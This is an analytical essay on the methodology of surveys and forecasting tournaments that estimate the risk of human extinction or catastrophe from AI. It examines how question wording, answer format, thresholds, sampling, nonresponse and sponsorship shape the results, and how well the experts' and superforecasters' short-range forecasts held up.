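AI Impacts tested question wording in the 2023 ESPAI by showing each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question. All three began "What probability do you put on" and concerned "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they differed in the cause named and in whether there was a deadline. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the following results.

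| Cause named | Deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on the version of the question. The 51.4% must come from the version about control, because only that version had a median of 10%.

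The answers about control are too high to be consistent with the others. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances of any kind. Yet the mean answer to the control question was 3.2 percentage points higher, a gap that chance would produce less than once in a hundred such experiments. The 2022 survey showed the same pattern, with means of 20.5% for the control question and 15.7% for the general one. Perhaps naming a cause makes the disaster easier to picture, and therefore makes it seem more likely.

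The medians make this effect look bigger than it was; the mean rose by only about a fifth. Most people answer in round numbers, so the median can double from 5% to 10% when the share of people answering 10% or more rises from 49% to 51%.

Nearly all respondents also answered the question about "extremely bad" outcomes. They had to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The median was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%, and 38% of respondents gave at least 10%. This is odd, because "extremely bad" covers more than extinction, and assuming such powerful machines should make a disaster more likely. Dividing 100% among the outcomes may have made respondents think about the good ones before they chose a number for the worst.

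The choice of question even affects whether researchers seem to have become less worried. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability they gave to extremely bad outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean for the first version in the table rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%.

Comparisons between separate surveys are much harder to interpret. The Harvard survey in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* adapted the first version of ESPAI's question, adding "unimpeded" in brackets and offering ranges instead of a blank box. The median answer before the event fell in the 40–60% range, about ten times ESPAI's 5%. The new wording may have contributed, but the respondents had also chosen to attend the event, and they answered more than two years after ESPAI's respondents. In ESPAI's randomised experiment, changing the wording moved the mean by at most five points. The Harvard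 mean was 34 points higher than ESPAI's, so most of that gap probably comes from who was asked and when.

### Percentages and odds

The largest recorded effect comes from the 912 college graduates whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed alongside the XPT. Most of them were from the United Kingdom and the United States, according to Williams. They first gave their estimates as percentages. In a follow-up survey, the institute showed them about ten known probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X".

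| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| Extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |

In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger says that the same people answered both times, so a different sample can't explain the drop. But the institute changed two things at once, so its results don't show whether the "1 in X" format or the examples caused the drop. A list of tiny probabilities may also have led respondents to think the researchers expected a tiny answer.

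When Karger's team later removed the lowest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest one left. They may have meant that the event was as unlikely as anything on the list. If so, the 1 in 30 million figure is no better a measure of their beliefs than the 2% figure was.

Examples don't always push estimates down. During the interview, Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she raised her estimate to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. This is one person's answer to one question, and she could use the lightning figure to think about stings, whereas nobody has a comparable frequency for machines wiping out humanity.

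People also disagree about which percentages are low. Karger recalls that when a journalist asked Lina Khan, who chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, about extinction from AI, she described herself as an optimist and then put the chance at about 15%.

### Would scientists do the same?

When Karger gave the interview in 2024, his team had not tried the "1 in X" format on experts or superforecasters. The effect may be smaller among scientists. A geneticist who works with mutation rates knows the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million, and Grace and colleagues suggest that quantitative training might make AI researchers less susceptible too.

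Experts in the XPT put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from causes outside human control, such as asteroid impacts, at 0.004%, or 1 in 25,000, and superforecasters gave almost the same figure. The experts' willingness to give such a small number is some indirect evidence against the idea that they gave 2% or 3% for AI only because they think in whole percentages. But asteroid impacts have a known frequency and AI extinction doesn't, so the experts may still have fallen back on a round number for AI.

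People who know a subject well can still find it hard to put probabilities on it. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes medical specialists who estimated probabilities for patients with cancer of the oesophagus. They felt uncomfortable with a scale from 0 to 1, and when they marked several answers on the same line, they seemed to space the marks so that they looked neat. Asking them to imagine 100 patients with certain characteristics didn't solve the problem, because the disease is rare in the Netherlands and they struggled to picture so many.

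AI Impacts doubts that ESPAI respondents who wrote 5% meant something far smaller. A researcher who believed 0.0001% and wanted a whole number would enter 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, and it would be strange if they had all meant a minuscule number. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject had had more time to compare AI with other unlikely events, yet their figures were similar to the others' or slightly higher. AI Impacts adds that it knows of only one result showing the drop among the college graduates.

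This defence works well for ESPAI's 5% but less well for the 2% from the XPT's specialists in other risks. AI Impacts suspects that many answers of 0% and 1% stand for tiny fractions of a per cent, and 2% is close to those answers. Pollsters could test this by randomly assigning physicists to answer in percentages, in the "1 in X" format without examples, or in that format with examples.

Even if the physicists' answers fell sharply, the lower numbers wouldn't necessarily be more accurate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is only correct if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose a physicist's reasoning gives a 1-in-30-million chance of AI extinction. She sees a 1% chance that the reasoning is flawed, and if it is, she would put the risk at 1%. Her overall estimate should be

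0.99 × (1 / 30,000,000) + 0.01 × 1% ≈ 0.01%.

That is 1 in 10,000, or 3,000 times her original figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that she has made a mistake. Ord and colleagues use estimates of the danger from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as their test case. Physicists had a well-tested theory for those estimates but have nothing similar for AI, so a very small estimate of AI risk needs an even better argument.

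### Five thresholds

The surveys also ask about different events. The table puts five thresholds in rough order of severity, with one figure for each.

| Threshold | Respondents | Period | Assumption | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) | XPT, AI experts | By 2100 | None | 3% (median) |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment | ESPAI, machine learning researchers | No deadline | None | 5% (median) |
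| Over 10% of humanity dead within five years | LEAP, experts | By 2100 | Rapid AI progress | 10% (median) |
| Over 1 million deaths, or an alternative such as $100 billion in damage | Delphi study, specialists in AI risk | By late 2030 | No new protections | 21.5% (mean, for dangerous capabilities) |
| $100 billion in damage, or 50 deaths | LEAP, experts | By 2050 | None | 62% (median) |

The estimates rise steadily as the harm gets smaller, but this is a coincidence, not a sign that respondents roughly agree. If the third row used LEAP's figure for slow progress, it would be 2%, and the death of a tenth of humanity would look less likely than extinction. That ordering would be incoherent as one person's opinion, but it can easily arise when different people answer under different assumptions.

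The thresholds can also be ranked by severity only roughly, because they don't all measure the same kind of harm. Permanent disempowerment, for example, doesn't have to involve any deaths.

In the XPT, the same people estimated the risk of both catastrophe, meaning the death of a tenth of humanity, and extinction, so comparing their answers isolates the effect of the threshold. AI experts thought AI was four times as likely to cause a catastrophe by 2100 as to cause extinction, and superforecasters thought it was nearly six times as likely. For disasters from any cause, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts gave 20% for catastrophe and 6% for extinction, while superforecasters gave 9% and 1%. The lower threshold therefore raised the estimates by a factor of between three and nine, depending on the group and the cause. Because this factor varies, readers can't use a fixed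 multiplier to convert one survey's extinction figure into another's catastrophe figure.

The threshold also affects how much two groups seem to disagree. The experts' estimate for extinction from any cause was six times the superforecasters', but their estimate for catastrophe was only about twice as high.

### Assumptions and deadlines

A question can also ask respondents to assume something about the future. Suppose an economist puts the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, the same as LEAP's medians. To keep the example simple, she considers only these two possibilities and gives rapid progress a 25% chance. Her overall estimate is

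0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4%.

If she read some impressive news and raised her probability of rapid progress to 50%, her overall estimate would become 6%, even though she wouldn't think either kind of progress was more dangerous than before.

This calculation works for one economist but not for a panel's medians, because medians don't show which experts gave which answers. The experts who expect rapid progress may also be the ones who fear it most, so LEAP's overall median could differ from 4% even if the typical expert gave rapid progress a 25% chance.

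Deadlines made a large difference in the XPT. By Hadshar's figures, the AI experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction was 150 times as high for 2100 as for 2030. In ESPAI, by contrast, adding a 100-year limit left the median at 5% and lowered the mean by less than two percentage points, which could be chance.

One explanation is that ESPAI's respondents thought AI would either destroy humanity within a century or not at all. Another is that they barely noticed the deadline. Each saw only one version of the question, while the XPT's participants forecast all three dates and would have noticed giving the same answer for 2030 and 2100. A survey of biologists would do better to ask about several dates together, so that respondents have to think about timing.

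Wording had a much bigger effect on ESPAI's forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. AI Impacts asked half the respondents how likely machines were to outperform humans at every task by certain dates, and asked the other half when that probability would reach certain levels. The first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years, while the second group's implied a 50% chance within 17 years.

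Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even larger difference. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, but the chance that all occupations would be fully automatable didn't reach 50% until 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the dates should be close together. Grace and colleagues don't know why they aren't, though some of the gap may come from other differences between the questions. For example, only the respondents asked about tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Estimates of the risk from AI by 2050 depend partly on how capable it will be by then, and these results suggest that many researchers don't have very settled views on that.

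### Lists and single worries

ESPAI also asked 1,345 researchers to rate how much concern 11 scenarios deserve over the next 30 years. About 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% thought the same about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. When the UCL team asked researchers for their single greatest worry, only 10.6% of answers mentioned malicious use of any kind.

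Much of this gap comes from the question format. Suppose every researcher thinks six scenarios deserve substantial concern. In a survey that asks for a rating of each scenario, all six would score 100%. If the same researchers could name only one, the six would split the 100% and average less than 17% each. The same views would look like general alarm in the first survey and like a set of minority concerns in the second.

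A list also reminds people of dangers they might not have thought of themselves. A chemist may rarely think about engineered viruses but still rate them an extreme concern when she sees them on a list. Her rating is sincere, but it doesn't show that she worries about them day to day. To learn what scientists already worry about, pollsters should ask the open question before showing the list.

### Does the question presuppose the threat?

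AI Impacts invited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, to take part in ESPAI, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answers to these could support alarming conclusions. He would rather see careful analysis of each risk than a survey about how much to worry.

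Katja Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. This is a good reason to include the question, though it doesn't address whether the wording biases the answers.

ESPAI's results suggest that the assumption Dietterich disliked did not inflate the headline figure. The question that assumed high-level machine intelligence produced a mean of 9%, while the three versions without that assumption produced means between 14% and 19%. Tim van Erven, the participant who regretted taking part, complained that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. The version that came closest to naming a mechanism, loss of control, drew the highest answers, so giving respondents more detail might well have made the headlines worse.

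Dietterich's broader point is harder to dismiss. Asking for the probability of extinction implies that sensible people consider it possible, which may discourage respondents from answering 0%. AI Impacts could look for part of this effect in its existing data, because a randomly chosen half of respondents rated everyday risks first. If they gave lower extinction estimates than the other half, that would show that context affects the answers. But everyone saw the extinction question, so the comparison can't show what they would have believed if nobody had asked.

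This problem is probably worse for scientists outside machine learning, since fewer of them have a settled view. Pollsters could reduce it by offering "I have no view" as an answer.

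## Who is asked and who answers

Only people who open the questionnaire can choose an "I have no view" option. About 85% of the machine learning researchers invited to the 2023 ESPAI did not respond. For some polls of working scientists, nobody knows how many people saw the link and ignored it. The scientists who take part may be more worried about AI than their colleagues, or less.

### Lists, links and panels

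A sampling frame is the list or channel through which pollsters reach possible respondents. For ESPAI, it was people who had published at six AI venues, so the survey doesn't measure the views of a typical chemist, or of an engineer at an AI company who never publishes. Of the 20,066 email addresses that Grace and colleagues found, 1,607 bounced or failed, which left 18,459 people who could have replied.

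In a probability sample, everyone in the sampling frame has a known chance of selection. The UCL team drew one by giving every author it found a 60% chance of an invitation. Random selection stops pollsters from favouring people they know, but it doesn't affect who replies, and only about 4% of the invited authors returned a usable answer. The results could therefore still have nonresponse bias, the error that arises if people who answer differ from those who don't.

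Self-selection is a bigger problem when there is no invitation list. Nature posted its 2026 poll online, and physics societies forwarded the AIP's survey link to their members. We can't calculate a response rate for either because we don't know how many people saw them.

Recruited, paid panels such as LEAP, by contrast, have excellent turnout, but most of the selection happened earlier, when the organisers decided whom to approach and those people decided whether to join.

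| Survey | How people were reached | Approached | Answered | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, wave 2 | Existing panel | 339 | 277 | 82% |
| European Research Council, 2023 | Holders of grants involving AI | 1,034 | 300 | 29% |
| Times Higher Education, 2017 | Living Nobel laureates | About 235 | 50 | 21% |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Direct invitations and nominations only | 826 | 163 | 20% |
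| ESPAI, 2023 | Email to every author with a working address | 18,459 | 2,778 | 15% |
| UCL, 2024 | Email to a random sample of authors | 99,516 | 4,260 | 4% |
| AIP, 2026 | Link sent by societies | Unknown | 2,249 | Unknown |
| Nature, 2026 | Poll posted online | Unknown | 1,907 | Unknown |

ESPAI's 15% response rate is not unusually low. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, and the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was around 10%. A 2009 survey of life scientists about biosecurity got 15.7%. A normal response rate can still leave plenty of room for bias.

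### What the missing answers could hide

Suppose a pollster invites 1,000 biologists and 150 reply. Of those, 40%, or 60 people, put the risk of extinction from AI at 10% or more. The other 850 could believe anything. If all of them would have given a lower figure, the true share is

60 / 1,000 = 6%.

If all of them would have given at least 10%, it is

(60 + 850) / 1,000 = 91%.

This range is 85 percentage points wide because 85% of the biologists did not reply. Inviting 100,000 biologists wouldn't narrow the range if the response rate stayed the same, although the published margin of error would become tiny.

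Neither extreme is plausible, but narrowing the range requires an assumption about who replies. Suppose worried biologists are twice as likely to reply as the others, and call the true share of worried biologists *p*. Then

2*p* / (2*p* + 1 − *p*) = 0.40,

which gives *p* = 25%. In this case, 60 of the 250 worried biologists replied (24%), and so did 90 of the 750 others (12%). If the unworried were twice as likely to reply, the true share would be 57%.

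The same arithmetic can test how far off ESPAI's results might be. At least half of its respondents, or about 75 of every 1,000 people invited, gave 5% or more for extinction or disempowerment. If only 100 of every 1,000 researchers held that view, then 75 of those 100 (75%) must have replied, but only 75 of the other 900 (8%). That gap is very hard to believe when the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress". The survey is therefore good evidence that such estimates are common among machine learning researchers, but much weaker evidence that the true median is 5% rather than 2%.

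### How AI Impacts looked for bias

Grace and colleagues used public information to compare random samples of 369 people who responded to ESPAI and 589 who did not. They looked at gender, region, citations, the year people started their PhDs, and whether they worked in industry or academia.

People in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average researcher. The figure was 66% for women, 69% for people with at least 1,000 citations and 84% for people in Asia. These gaps probably had little effect on the headline result. Researchers in industry and academia gave the same median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. Women tended to expect less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they were only about a tenth of the people on the list. Respondents who took their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10%, so having too few of them would make researchers look less worried than they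 are.

Grace and colleagues found that most of these characteristics had little to do with respondents' opinions about AI, which seriously limits this check. A sample could match the whole field on age, employer and citations and still contain far too many or too few worried people.

AI Impacts also checked whether people had quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Even if the people who dropped out or skipped the question were the least worried, the median would still be 5%. That calculation excludes the people who left after looking at the first few pages without answering anything, about 15% of those who opened the survey. If all of them would have said 0%, the true median would be roughly the 41st percentile of the published answers. AI Impacts doubts that many of them left because of the mention of extinction,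 since it first comes up on the third page.

Some researchers may have recognised the organisers and guessed the subject. In 2022 the team sent invitations with different logos and affiliations, including some from organisations known for their work on AI risk, and found no systematic effect on response rates. Grace concedes that this was not a careful experiment.

The 5% median among respondents who had hardly thought about the subject shows that committed activists did not produce the headline figure. But these respondents may differ from equally uninterested researchers who did not respond.

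Grace and colleagues give conflicting figures for how much more worried the interested respondents were. They report that 71% of those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, but they also report a median of 5% for people who had thought more, on what appears to be the same question. Both figures can't be right, because if 71% of a group answered above 10%, the group's median must be above 10% too. On the separate question about extinction or disempowerment, the median was 9% for people who had thought more and 5% for those who had thought less. If interest in the subject makes people more likely to reply, the survey probably overstates the typical estimate somewhat.

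### Four lists, four answers

An early survey shows how much the choice of list can matter. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents to assume that machines will one day carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, the worst being "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

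| Group | Invited | Response rate | Mean probability of the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 49% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | About 250 | 10% | 6% |
| 100 highly cited AI authors | 100 | 29% | 8% |

People at the philosophy conference were often critical of claims about easy progress in AI, but they still gave the worst outcome more than twice the probability that the highly cited authors did. Müller and Bostrom describe this as a difference between "theoretical" and "technical" groups. That description doesn't fit the group with the highest figure, the attendees of the conferences on general intelligence, because the vast majority of them did technical work. Their choice to attend a conference on building human-level AI or on its risks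 seems to predict their answers better than whether they did technical work.

Response rates also affected the overall result. Participants in the conferences on general intelligence received 20% of the invitations but supplied 42% of the responses. Müller and Bostrom give an overall mean of 18%. If each group counted in proportion to the number of people invited, the mean would be

(88 × 18% + 111 × 24% + 250 × 6% + 100 × 8%) / 549 ≈ 12%.

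That correction lowers the headline figure by a third, but it adjusts only for differences between the groups. The 26 Greek researchers who replied may have differed from the 224 who did not.

The two organisers had also run or hosted the conferences, so those participants knew who was asking. They told the highly cited authors by letter that the results would appear in a book subtitled *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, which is a much stronger hint than anything in ESPAI's invitation. The survey provides very little evidence about scientists outside machine learning. Of the 170 responses, 107 came from computer scientists, ten from mathematicians or physicists and three from people in biology, physiology or neuroscience.

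### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard about a book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department then questioned him and raised counterarguments. The two men wrote *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, which reports what the audience thought.

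About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which the paper reports as 70%. Only eight of the 89 were faculty or academic researchers, and another 23 worked in a scientific field outside academia, so the result doesn't represent the opinion of Harvard scientists. Attendance was also voluntary, so scientists who found the book's title ridiculous could stay away.

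Even the audience's opinion is uncertain. After the event, 58 of the 89 respondents (65%) put the risk at 40% or more. The other 91 attendees didn't answer, so the share of the whole audience could be anywhere from 32% to 83%. The survey was anonymous, but some people may still have felt pressure to agree with a speaker who was in the room.

The change in opinion is better evidence than the level of opinion, because the same people answered twice. Of the 35 who changed their estimates, 29 raised them and six lowered them. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The event took about an hour, and its effect was clearer than that of the short readings in Field's experiment. But people who attend an evening event to hear an argument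 may be easier to persuade than a biologist who receives it by email.

People who work on AI risk don't necessarily give estimates as high as these. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* describes an older survey of people working in AI safety and governance, whose median estimate for an AI-related catastrophe was about 10%, with individual answers ranging from 0.1% to 100%. The Harvard audience began the evening at about five times that median, though the questions and dates differ too much for a close comparison.

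### Experts who know the same people

Selection can be just as strong in a panel whose members spend months on their forecasts. In the XPT, experts were much more likely than superforecasters to have attended an effective altruism meetup (42% versus 9%), and they gave higher estimates of extinction risk.

The groups differed in training and forecasting experience as well as in their ties to effective altruism, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap between them has to do with the movement. Attending one meetup is also a weak tie, and some people presumably attended because they were already worried about AI.

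If 42% of the 80 experts had been to a meetup, about 34 had attended one and 46 had not. In the worst case, everyone in the first group gave a higher estimate than anyone in the second. The median for all 80 would then be at about the 88th percentile of the 46, making it a very poor guide to what experts without this tie believed. If the two groups gave similar answers, the tie would make no difference. Separate medians for the two groups would be far more informative than the 42% alone.

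### Who pays for the survey

The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* reports a survey of 111 national security specialists, conducted between April and July 2026. The project's partners included the Forecasting Research Institute and the Future of Life Institute, which also supported the project and campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence. Respondents included officials, military officers and technical experts, so they are at best a group similar to scientists outside machine learning.

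Of these respondents, 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe (defined as at least 10 million deaths) by 2050, so the median was presumably below 5%. The press release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), opens instead with the result that a majority saw the risk of catastrophe as "at or above their tolerance" for continuing to pursue global leadership in AI.

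That majority is 61% of those who answered both relevant questions, a condition the press release omits. It also includes anyone whose estimate equalled the level they would accept, such as someone who put the risk at 1% and would accept 1%. An organisation that wanted to reassure people could have used the same data for the headline "Most national security experts put AI catastrophe risk below 5%".

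There is no evidence that the sponsor changed any answers or chose the headline. Its representative called the survey a "wake up call" in the press release, which is reasonable for a campaigning organisation but a good reason to read the full results. The sample probably matters more than the sponsor. About 93% of respondents had already engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, so the survey doesn't show what a typical general or diplomat thinks.

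AI Impacts has faced similar suspicions about its funders. Grace replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find and that much of it goes to respondents to reduce bias, which would be odd if the aim were a biased result. This is a good answer to the charge of rigging, but funders also influence which questions anyone asks, as the publishers' polls about chatbots show.

### Why people answer, and why they refuse

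People often suspect that those worried about AI are keener to take part, and there is some evidence for this. A few people wrote to AI Impacts to check that colleagues interested in AI safety had received their invitations, and Grace thinks this community probably is overrepresented. Her rough upper limit on its size is the 10.3% of respondents who said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

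Some sceptics refuse on principle to answer these surveys. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI, told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Thomas Dietterich declined ESPAI after reading its questions. In 2024 AI Impacts let people who declined the survey explain why. Of the 12 who explained, two wanted to avoid consequences they expected from such research, such as campaigns to slow AI down. If refusals like these are common, surveys overstate how worried researchers are.

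But other sceptics answer to register their objection. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 17.8% of respondents rejected the questionnaire's premise by ticking a box saying that no method would ever contribute to machines that can do most human jobs. Müller and Bostrom had encouraged such responses in their invitation by asking people to respond even if they thought the exercise "futile or misguided".

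Müller and Bostrom also tried to check whether non-respondents held different views. They picked 28 at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 highly cited authors, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did, and their answers didn't support the idea that non-respondents expect powerful AI to arrive later. But three answers are weak evidence, the other 25 people still hadn't responded, and the comparison was about dates, not catastrophe.

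Most people who ignore a survey probably have no strong feelings about it. A botanist may delete an email about AI because she has a grant application due. Her absence would distort results like ESPAI's if she would have answered 0.01% when pressed, but not if she would have answered 5%. When a poll is openly advertised as being about AI risk, the overall bias probably runs towards worry, because people who fear a disaster have more reason to spend fifteen minutes on a questionnaire than people who are indifferent. An invitation that doesn't mention risk should reduce this bias, though nobody can be sure by how much.

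### A better survey

Pollsters could avoid most of these faults without a much larger budget. They would draw a separate random sample of working physicists, biologists, chemists and economists, using lists taken from publications or the full membership rolls of learned societies. To estimate a share near 40% to within about five percentage points, they would need roughly 370 replies per discipline, or 1,480 in total.

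It would be better to get those replies from few invitations than from many. At ESPAI's response rate, 370 replies would take about 2,460 invitations, while at a 60% rate they would take about 620. If 40% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, the share of everyone invited who hold that view could be anywhere from 24% to 64% at the higher rate, compared with 6% to 91% at ESPAI's, with no assumptions about those who didn't reply. A rate of 60% would be hard to reach, but Grace and colleagues found in a pilot that offering $50 raised responses substantially. AI Impacts mentions spending about $100,000 on payments, and the same sum would give 1,480 scientists about $68 each.

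To measure nonresponse bias, AI Impacts also suggests paying some people much more than $50 to respond. Pollsters could offer $50 to a random half of the biologists and $300 to the rest. Suppose 20% of the first half reply and 50% of the second. If the median answer is 2% in both halves, the reluctant biologists probably think much like the eager ones. If it is 2% in the first half but 0.1% in the second, the results of cheaper surveys have been too high. The pollsters could then phone a random sample of those who still hadn't replied and ask only the question about extinction.

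The invitation should come from a body with no known position on AI, such as a learned society, and describe the subject as the future of science and society. Asking about pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI would give sceptics less reason to think that someone wanted an alarming answer. Joint funding from a group worried about extinction and a group that thinks the worry is overblown would also help, particularly if both groups agreed on the questions and the main results table before anyone saw the data.

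Finally, the pollsters should ask respondents whether they have worked on AI safety, attended effective altruism events or built machine learning systems, and publish each discipline's results with and without those who have. A biologist could still make up a 2% estimate on the spot, so the pollsters should also ask respondents how long they had thought about the risk before the survey.

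## Forecasting records and the weight each group deserves

A better survey would show what biologists and physicists believe about AI catastrophe, but not whether they are right. When groups disagree, one way to choose between them is to check whose earlier forecasts came true. Nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction, but the XPT's participants also forecast events only a few years away, such as AI test scores and the price of hydrogen. The organisers have since compared those forecasts with what happened.

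### The XPT's short-range questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores forecasts on the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers by mid-2025. These questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI.

Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both superforecasters and experts did far better than a sample of the educated public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at about the 3rd percentile.

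Neither group forecast especially well, though. Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of all the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still did not beat the trend algorithm.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three language model tests (mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension) and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

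| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave the Olympiad result 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. Someone who had trusted the two groups equally on AI should therefore have moved to odds of 3.7 to 1 in the experts' favour. Multiplying the ratios for all four outcomes gives about 65 to 1, but this assumes the outcomes were independent. All four depended on how fast language models improved, so together they provide little more evidence than one outcome would.

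Climate technology progressed more slowly than either group expected. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. In both fields the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. The AI experts may have understood their subject better, or specialists may tend to expect a lot from their own technology and AI happened to advance quickly.

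The institute's summary gives no separate scores on the AI questions for the tournament's biologists, nuclear specialists and climate researchers, so the XPT results can't show whether these outside scientists, whose median forecast for AI extinction was 2%, predicted AI better or worse than the AI experts. The institute presumably has the data to work this out.

The study checked whether accurate forecasters were more or less worried than inaccurate ones. The correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This weakens an earlier argument by sceptics, who pointed out that the participants who best predicted other people's forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. Skill at predicting actual events shows no such pattern. However, 38 questions measure a person's skill poorly, and a noisy measure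 pushes any correlation towards zero, so a real link could exist without showing up yet.

### More questions with answers

AI progress had also exceeded forecasts in a contest before the XPT. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, began collecting predictions of AI test scores. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that superforecasters on the site Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margin, while Steinhardt and the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

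*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives a less favorable account of the experts, saying they underpredicted progress even more than forecasters did. It cites the survey AI Impacts ran in mid-2022. Both accounts could be right, because researchers who join a contest and see their scores after a year have a chance to learn from them, while those who fill in a long questionnaire get no such feedback.

More recently, LEAP's panel also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a late-2025 survey about a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five, and that earlier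 models had solved three between them. The improvement was therefore smaller than it looks, but GPT-5.2 still reached 33% several years earlier than the median expert expected.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The Forecasting Research Institute reports medians of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. Before the survey closed, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. Superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks in 2028, two years earlier than experts did. The case for discounting superforecasters as slow to take AI seriously therefore rests on their views in 2022.

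The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in late summer 2025, LEAP's experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, and 20% by 2030. Superforecasters, the public and every category of expert gave similar figures. In September 2026, AI generated a solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, as Brandenberger and colleagues recount in their survey of young mathematicians. Some respondents had given low answers partly because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, which they thought made an early date almost impossible. A quarter of the experts had put the chance by 2030 at 50% or more, and it would be useful to know what they think about catastrophe.

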